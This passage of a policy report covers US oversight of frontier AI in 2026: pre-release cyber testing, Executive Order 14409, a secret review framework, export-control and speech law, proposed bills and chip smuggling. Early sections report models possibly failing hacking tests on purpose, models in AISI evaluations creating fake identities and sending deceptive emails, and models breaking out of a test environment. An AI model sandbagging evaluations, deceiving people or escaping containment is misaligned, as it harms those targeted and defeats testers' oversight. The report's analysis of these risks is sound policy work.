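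The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour, and the test did not measure hacking skill. Suspicion is probably a bigger problem for tests of safeguards, where a refusal counts as good behaviour, than for a test like ExploitBench, where the attack either works or doesn't. But a model could also fail a hacking task deliberately. Because a high score is hard to fake, the main risk is that testers wrongly clear a dangerous model.

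The risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon is also hard to judge from its written answers, because it may correctly describe a procedure that the user still cannot carry out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that avoided this problem by testing 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

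The trial is good evidence about marginal risk because it measures what people achieved rather than what a model wrote. It weakens the claim that a model which does well on biology questions must also greatly help someone trying to make a weapon. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. It found no significant difference, but a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. The participants were novices, so it does not show how much a trained biologist would gain.

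Trials like this are also slow. The results came out more than half a year after the tested models were released, by which time developers had released better ones. A government with 30 days to examine a model would have to rely on quicker and less realistic tests.

Testing can itself cause harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models went after real targets.

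The same month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski think the people running the test failed to contain the models. They argue that regulators focus on the terms of public release and give too little attention to how people deploy models. If they are right, a model could pass every pre-release test and still do damage because a customer gave it too much access.

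### Executive Order 14409

The US government's system for examining models before release comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses the tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order contains no compute threshold, so the NSA could designate Quillmere's best model, which fell just below 10^26 operations, if it were good enough at hacking. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was useless for cyberattacks.

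A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, under the order the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many accounts instead describe this as 30 days before public release.

Suppose Quillmere wants to give its new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027. The government could have it from 30 January. Quillmere and the government would choose the partners together, and the partners would use the model to look for weaknesses in important systems, such as those of banks and utilities. The public would get the model later, but the order sets no date for this, so a bank in London might wait much longer than 30 days.

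Early access gives defenders a head start. A software company could use the model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker used the same model to find it. This can reduce harm even if the government learns nothing new from its tests.

Taking part is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can designate a model whether or not its developer cooperates. The order requires the NSA to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". It sets no penalty for refusing to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

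### The framework the White House did not publish

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with leading AI companies but did not publish it, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the meetings.

Axios reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", without explaining either term. The second could extend to biology, which the executive order's cyber tests do not cover. During the government's 30-day period, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and its own employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were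 nearly ready for release.

If this account is right, the framework exempts open-weight models, for which early testing would be most valuable because Quillmere cannot recall published weights. It does cover hosted models, which Quillmere can switch off. The framework also explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after their release.

Officials may have thought that open-weight models were still too weak to need review, and the Kimi K3 results partly supported that view. The framework also depends on cooperation that Chinese developers have no reason to offer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But an American company could also publish a powerful open-weight model, and the exemption would apply to it. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending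 the framework to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

Foreign governments do not know how the framework applies to them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any of them could be a trusted partner. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. This matters especially to Britain, because its AISI tests American models before their release and relies on the developers' cooperation.

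The government has resisted attempts to obtain the text. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the executive order classified only the benchmarking and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies.

On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 relevant records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged internal communications. It had not published the framework by early November.

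### Secret benchmarks

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If a developer knows the tasks, it can train its model on them, or train the model to fail them. Publishing detailed tasks could also teach attackers, and the NSA may draw on flaws and methods that it does not want rivals to know about. By contrast, anyone can repeat ExploitBench's tests and check the scores, but a developer can also prepare for them.

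But secrecy makes errors hard to find. If the NSA designated Quillmere's model because of a badly designed task, Quillmere might never learn which task it was. An allied government told only that a model had crossed a classified threshold could not judge whether the danger justified cutting off its hospitals' access to it. Outsiders also could not tell whether the NSA had applied the same standard to two competing companies.

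Testers can keep the tasks secret and still publish the kind of ability they tested, the number of tasks, the conditions and the scores. UK AISI and CAISI did roughly this for Kimi K3, using both public and private benchmarks. Because two governments were involved, each could also check the other's work.

The American half of that arrangement has since weakened. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials had also asked it to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people thought closer ties with the White House might bring it more money and influence, while critics feared officials would alter or suppress its findings.

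### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics from different political camps argue that the voluntary system amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary" approval system, and Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, made much the same complaint to Nolan. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case at greatest length.

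Their best evidence is what happened to OpenAI. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. Instead, it released the model to a small group of trusted partners and said it did so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models offline.

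Secrecy makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which a president gives one political party early access to a new model, or delays a company's release while a competitor he has invested in goes ahead. The article concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders could not tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

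Under section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some officials had wanted mandatory testing, but David Sacks secured a voluntary framework and a shorter review period, and pushed for the language against licensing. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reports that officials still described the system as voluntary in November, when Lutnick and others discussed pre-release testing at a White House meeting.

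On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX AI signed a one-page accord in which the companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023, but notes that the companies also agreed to let outside experts work inside their organisations and warn of dangers.

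The denial in section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, so it does not stop an agency from using other laws. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, which would include the Commerce Department's power over exports. The White House can therefore correctly say that the executive order creates no licensing system, even though a developer that ignores a request can reasonably expect trouble under export law.

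A licensing system normally requires a company to apply, lets the government refuse, and punishes the company if it goes ahead anyway. The framework, as reported, does none of these things on paper. The government came close to doing all three in practice in June and July 2026, before it had finished the framework. Since August, outsiders have been unable to tell whether the government has asked a developer to delay a release or exclude foreign customers, or whether any developer has refused. Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a public one, and some of their proposals would make government approval mandatory.

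## What the law allows

Until Congress passes one of these proposals, the government has to rely on laws written for other purposes, mainly the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). In 2026 the administration used the Act to restrict a chatbot and to regulate data centres that rent out computing power. It is uncertain whether anyone can get a court to review either use. If someone does, whether the court upholds it will depend on a few definitions in the Act.

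### Power over rented computing

ECRA lets the government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of an "item", which means a commodity, software or technology. Since 2009 BIS had treated renting out computing power as a service rather than an item.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to control remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) says BIS could then require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). WilmerHale report that BIS had urged Congress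 to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power, but BIS issued its rule on rented computing in November without the Act.

Anyone who challenges the rule will quote these statements, but courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted. Members may vote for a bill to clarify a power that already exists, and this bill also goes further than the November rule.

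ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so the item does not have to move. The government can therefore argue that BIS is regulating what people do with exported chips, which export law has long covered. For example, a factory that imports a machine tool to make car parts may need permission before using it to make missile parts.

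This argument works better for some parts of the rule than for others. It is strong if, for example, an American supplier is about to ship H100s to a Norwegian data centre and knows that a Chinese company will rent 1,000 of them. The shipment is an ordinary export, and BIS can base a licence requirement on how the buyer will use the goods.

If the Norwegian operator already has the chips and takes on the Chinese customer a year later, BIS has to show that either the end use or the end user has changed. The operator can reply that it is still the end user and is still using the chips to run a data centre. The export regulations slightly support its claim to be the end user, because they describe the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and the Chinese company never receives a chip. But BIS can argue that the end use is the work the chips do, which has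 changed from Norwegian payrolls to a Chinese language model. BIS probably has the better argument, though no court has decided the point.

The rule's legal basis is weakest when it is applied to an operator that had a Chinese customer before November and keeps that customer. Neither the use nor the user has changed, yet the operator must get a licence by 17 February 2027. WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would otherwise break.

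The argument fails for a data centre in Oregon, because its chips have never left the United States and so cannot be transferred within a foreign country. This may be why the November rule leaves out computing rented inside the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about Norway and let BIS extend its controls to Oregon. It could also help the government with hosted models, since using Fable 5 over the internet is remote access in the ordinary sense. But BIS would still have to treat the weights as a controlled item, and it removed its only list entry for them in November.

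The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, after which its supporters would have to start again in both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) suggests that Congress may restrict chip exports before then, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to put stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

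### Challenging an export decision in court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies must invite public comments before they issue a rule, and a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code, which is part of ECRA, exempts export controls from both provisions. BIS can therefore issue a rule without waiting for comments, and a company cannot ask a court to set the rule aside as arbitrary or unsupported. The main exception is for civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after offering a formal hearing.

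A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution, because courts will not assume that Congress meant to block such claims unless it said so very clearly. It can also claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power Congress gave it. If the government prosecutes, the company can argue that the rule does not cover its conduct, but it has to risk a conviction to make that argument.

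*Ultra vires* claims are hard to win because a plaintiff has to show an obvious violation of the statute, and a reasonable disagreement about its meaning is not enough. In 2020 BIS added Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, to its list of restricted companies over alleged forced labour. The company sued, arguing that ECRA did not allow BIS to list anyone for human rights reasons. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington considered the argument despite section 4821, but found it unlikely to succeed.

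The June order to Anthropic would be easier to challenge in court than most. BIS's published advice was that access alone is not an export, so a judge might find that the Commerce Department had gone beyond the statute. The department could use the order's novelty in its defence, arguing that nobody had applied the definition of an export to a model like Fable 5 before and that an agency cannot obviously violate a rule whose meaning is unsettled.

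Officials may have to act within hours on intelligence that they cannot disclose, and a judge is badly placed to decide whether a Russian agency is about to get hold of a model. These are good reasons to limit judicial review by letting the government act first and explain later, but not to excuse it from explaining at all.

Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, notes that the government presented its evidence against Fable 5 verbally and ended the dispute through private letters. It never published a standard for imposing or lifting such an order. Maldonado wants developers to get written notice, time to fix the problem, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. In a real emergency, officials could provide all of these a few days after the shutdown. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the government tests frontier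 models, but no published standard connects a test result to a restriction. Without such a standard, even a court with full powers of review would have little basis for judging the government's decision.

### The Legion case

Legion, the customer that sued over the June order, is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion said it had lost the main tool behind its product and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argued that neither ECRA nor the export regulations treat using a hosted model as a release of technology, and that the order restricted "informational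 materials", which are protected under sanctions law.

The Commerce Department lifted its remaining restrictions a week later. No ruling appears to have followed, and it is unclear whether the case is still pending.

A case becomes moot when a court can no longer give the plaintiff a useful remedy. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion wanted a judge to cancel the directive and planned to ask for a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Once the directive was gone, neither order would have had any effect. A claim for damages might have survived, but the federal government is generally immune from such claims.

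Two exceptions could help Legion. Under the first, a defendant that voluntarily stops the disputed conduct usually has to show that it will not start again. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the government in 2024 in *FBI v. Fikre*, after the government removed a man from the No Fly List while he was suing over his place on it. The second covers disputes that end too quickly for a court to decide them but are likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. The June order ended quickly, after eighteen days. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, but the exception requires that it be likely to happen to Legion again.

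Another difficulty for Legion is that the order was addressed to Anthropic, so the government can say that Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationalities. That argument does not work for the Canadian developers, whom the order covered directly. Anthropic had the strongest case but did not sue. While Legion was suing, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to settle, so the legal question may stay open for years.

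### Licensing the publication of weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before publishing. In the 1990s two Americans used this principle to challenge export controls on encryption. At the time, the government treated encryption much as some officials now want to treat AI.

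Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that he needed a licence because posting it online would export it, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in his favour. It found that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, set no firm time limits and did not let courts review a refusal. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the opinion never became binding precedent.

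Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computing and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government may still regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest in doing so and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

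Both courts in these suits accepted that source code is speech, but neither finally decided what kind of licence the Constitution allows. Hoefer therefore overstates the outcome in treating the debates that followed as having settled that the government can control intangible code.

For now, American developers do not need a licence to publish weights, because the EAR exclude published material, which includes any file posted online for anyone to download. But the exclusion is in the regulations, not in ECRA, so BIS could narrow it. BIS already sets special conditions for some published encryption code and could try something similar for weights trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If it did, a developer would have a strong reason to bring the constitutional challenge that the encryption cases left unresolved.

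If BIS did this and refused Quillmere a licence to publish its frontier model, Quillmere would argue that publishing weights is part of scientific work, since researchers study, modify and criticise them. The government would answer that no one can read 2 trillion numbers, and that it was restricting what the file can do. The Bernstein panel left open whether object code, which weights resemble, is speech. The government's case would therefore be stronger than in the 1990s, particularly if tests showed that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks. But its case would be much weaker if a Chinese company had already published an equally capable model, because the restriction would then limit speech without preventing much harm.

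Licensing procedure could matter as much as the nature of model weights. The Supreme Court has generally required licensing schemes that cover speech to set a short deadline for decisions and provide quick access to a judge. ECRA provides neither in a form that would clearly satisfy a court. Section 4821 protects BIS from ordinary lawsuits over chip sales, but it could count against BIS in a case about publication.

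Foreign users would find it harder to bring such a case. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the bank in London could not challenge its loss of access to Quillmere's answers on First Amendment grounds. Quillmere could still assert its own right to speak to foreigners.

### Emergency sanctions

Sanctions law extends to services, so it might be a better fit if export law covers only items. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury Department already uses the Act to bar Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia.

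In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict trade in information or "informational materials", such as books and films. A later amendment extended the protection to any format or medium. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this protection when they blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Congress passed a separate law on TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. That history suggests that a specific statute is legally safer than an emergency order for restricting something that carries speech.

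The Treasury interprets the amendment as exempting only materials that already exist. Published weights exist before anyone downloads them, so they could well qualify. A chatbot writes its reply only after the customer asks, so the government can argue that its replies are not exempt. Sanctions law may therefore be more useful against hosted models than against open ones.

The amendment also has an exception for some materials that the government already controls under export law. Relying on it would reopen the question of whether the model is subject to export control, which sanctions were supposed to avoid.

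Harvard Law Review considers another possibility, a 2019 executive order that protects American communications networks from foreign adversaries. That order was written mainly to keep foreign technology out of the United States, and it requires officials to identify the adversary. The June order covered Britain and Canada, which would not qualify as adversaries. Sanctions would make more sense against a named Chinese laboratory or Russian intelligence service.

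### American law and chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced ones. A server containing these chips could go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The US government controls such shipments through the foreign direct product rule.

The rule applies when two conditions are met. First, the item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly all advanced chips meet this condition because their makers use American design programs and machines. The second condition concerns the item's destination or recipient. If both are met, the EAR apply to the foreign-made chip as they would to one shipped from the United States, and a seller in Taiwan or Malaysia, for example, may need a licence from BIS.

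ECRA gives this rule a solid basis in American law because it covers foreigners who deal in items under US jurisdiction. Other governments may not accept that claim of jurisdiction. States generally agree that a country may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do. But when a Malaysian company buys a Taiwanese server, its only connection to the United States is the technology used to make the chips.

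In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany objected, and the British and French governments ordered companies to fulfil their contracts. The United States penalised several firms, then lifted the restrictions that November. The Europeans could resist because they had the equipment and the factories, and strongly wanted the gas.

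The US government has more leverage over AI chips, because a data centre that loses access to Nvidia cannot easily get comparable hardware elsewhere. Companies may comply with American rules for that reason alone, even if they doubt the rules' legal basis. ABP Live reports that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

Having leverage over a buyer does not entitle American officials to search its buildings abroad. Commerce Department agents worked with Singapore's police to inspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, The Korea Times reports. The United States also needs allies' help to control exports of chipmaking machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies supply some of the most important ones. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill from April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt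 restrictions similar to U.S. ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). If they did not, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. This might produce agreement faster than diplomacy would, but it gives allies a reason to redesign their products without American parts.

The foreign direct product rule would do little to restrict a Chinese open-weight model. Once the weights are public, the exclusion for published software applies, and a company in Jakarta that downloads them from a Chinese server may have no American supplier for the US government to pressure.

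### Three proposals for a new regulator

Three bills would give the government direct power over models, whether or not an export is involved. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

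| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | In July's version, duties depend on a company's revenue and resources | Before the release of an advanced model | Before a developer uses a frontier model internally or releases it |
| Approval | No general approval; July's version allows emergency orders | Required before release | Commerce can block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous |
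| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Conditions for approval | Binding standards set by the government |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The July version of FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, notes that these orders could cover models a developer uses only internally, and that the new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would run most of the system, appears in only one line, in the definitions. This official would have 180 days to write the main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section*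 (2026). Developers would have to report thefts of model weights, which would help the government respond when a foreign state steals them.

The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would let regulators limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall about fifteenfold in those 18 months.

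The bills could also make decisions easier to challenge in court. If Congress puts these powers outside ECRA and does not exempt them from the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer could ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary refusal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" alongside civil penalties and emergency powers. How well this protects developers will depend on the deadlines and appeal rights in the final text.

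#### What would change for foreign users

If any of the three bills had been in force in June 2026, the government could have acted against Fable 5 without calling a chat session an export. Under FRONTIER, it would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a narrow bypass that exposed a few known software flaws would probably not have qualified. MONITOR would have required approval before Anthropic released the model. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model first, and the Commerce Secretary could have blocked it.

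These powers concern whether a model is safe to deploy, regardless of the user's nationality. A regulator that blocked Fable 5 to protect against foreign hackers would normally block it for Americans too. That is a fairer test of whether the danger is serious, since officials would have to accept losing the model at home. But the bills would not give the government a ready way to let a hospital in Ohio use a model while keeping it from a Russian intelligence service. It would still need export or sanctions law for that.

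Approval before release would matter most for American open-weight models. MONITOR and SAFE could stop Quillmere before it published dangerous weights. An emergency order under FRONTIER would have the same effect only if it were issued before publication. A mandatory approval system would also face the free-speech objections raised in the encryption cases, so its standards and deadlines would need to be clear.

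The American AI Security Act, a separate House bill, would helpfully set a deadline for government review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would get 30 days to examine a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Unlike the June 2026 executive order, the bill would make the review compulsory and cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

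The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned at least $500 million the year before. At the earlier assumption of $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million pays for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so Quillmere's best model would not be covered. A newly released model might not be covered either, because it would have no earnings from the previous year.

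The Remote Access Security Act is meant to settle the dispute over rented computing. None of these testing and shutdown bills would do that, and they would also do little about a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China.

All of these bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will have enough votes to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes both chambers.

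## What can be verified and enforced

Whichever of these bills Congress passes, officials can enforce it only if they can find out where chips are, who is using them and who holds a model's weights. They know most about where chips are, because factories, exporters and customs offices keep records of physical goods, but they still lose track of many.

### Smuggled chips

A chip can work for years after its sale, and a government would need to know where the chip is throughout to enforce the export licence. Officials usually have only the exporter's paperwork and an occasional inspection.

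Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of chip smuggling to China. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

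The two results are close, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators and journalists find 80 per cent of smuggled chips, and 3 million if they find 10 per cent. Epoch AI assumed about 25 per cent as its central estimate, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with it. They do not confirm it independently, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the think tank CNAS. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

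Customs records can also provide evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries sometimes classify the same goods differently, but a gap this large is hard to explain by classification alone.

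Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million of servers to China and alleges that the buyer had nowhere to store or use most of what it ordered. An exporter could have checked whether the buyer had the space before shipping. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore.

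### The Megaspeed affair

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in storage, in transit or in China. If they were running in a declared data centre, they would draw roughly 50 megawatts or more, which an electricity company would notice.

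International Business Times UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments.

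At that hearing, on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had not knowingly broken export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

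Senators also questioned Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had not given her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) notes that, as of November, the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about her.

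For export policy, the more important question is whether the government can rely on a seller to police its customers. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, after hearing Nvidia's general counsel in private, said the company's controls had suited a maker of video-game chips. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer. But better staff could not have made Megaspeed give access to its premises, and more than two years after the investigation began, the government has not publicly established where the missing chips are.

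### Checking a chip's location

A chip could report its own position, but a smuggler might falsify the report. Timed signals are harder to fake because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

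Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Singapore, Sumatra or much of peninsular Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

If the chip's reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres from the server. That range includes both Malaysia and Shenzhen, so the delay can't distinguish a smuggled chip from one in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance, so accuracy depends on how close the server is and how direct the connection is. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area.

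Timing a chip's reply to a server works well for showing that a chip in Johor is not in Shenzhen, but it works badly near a border. To show that a chip in northern Vietnam is within 100 kilometres of a server, the reply has to arrive in less than 0.67 milliseconds, so the server would probably have to be in the same city.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 technical ways to monitor or restrict chips, considers the software version of this check achievable soon. It cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a total cost of less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the secret key.

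The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it in a device closer to the server. It also cannot locate a chip that is disconnected from the network, so a law would have to specify what happens when a chip stops replying, since its owner might simply have put it in storage. Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using the chip, so an H100 in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass.

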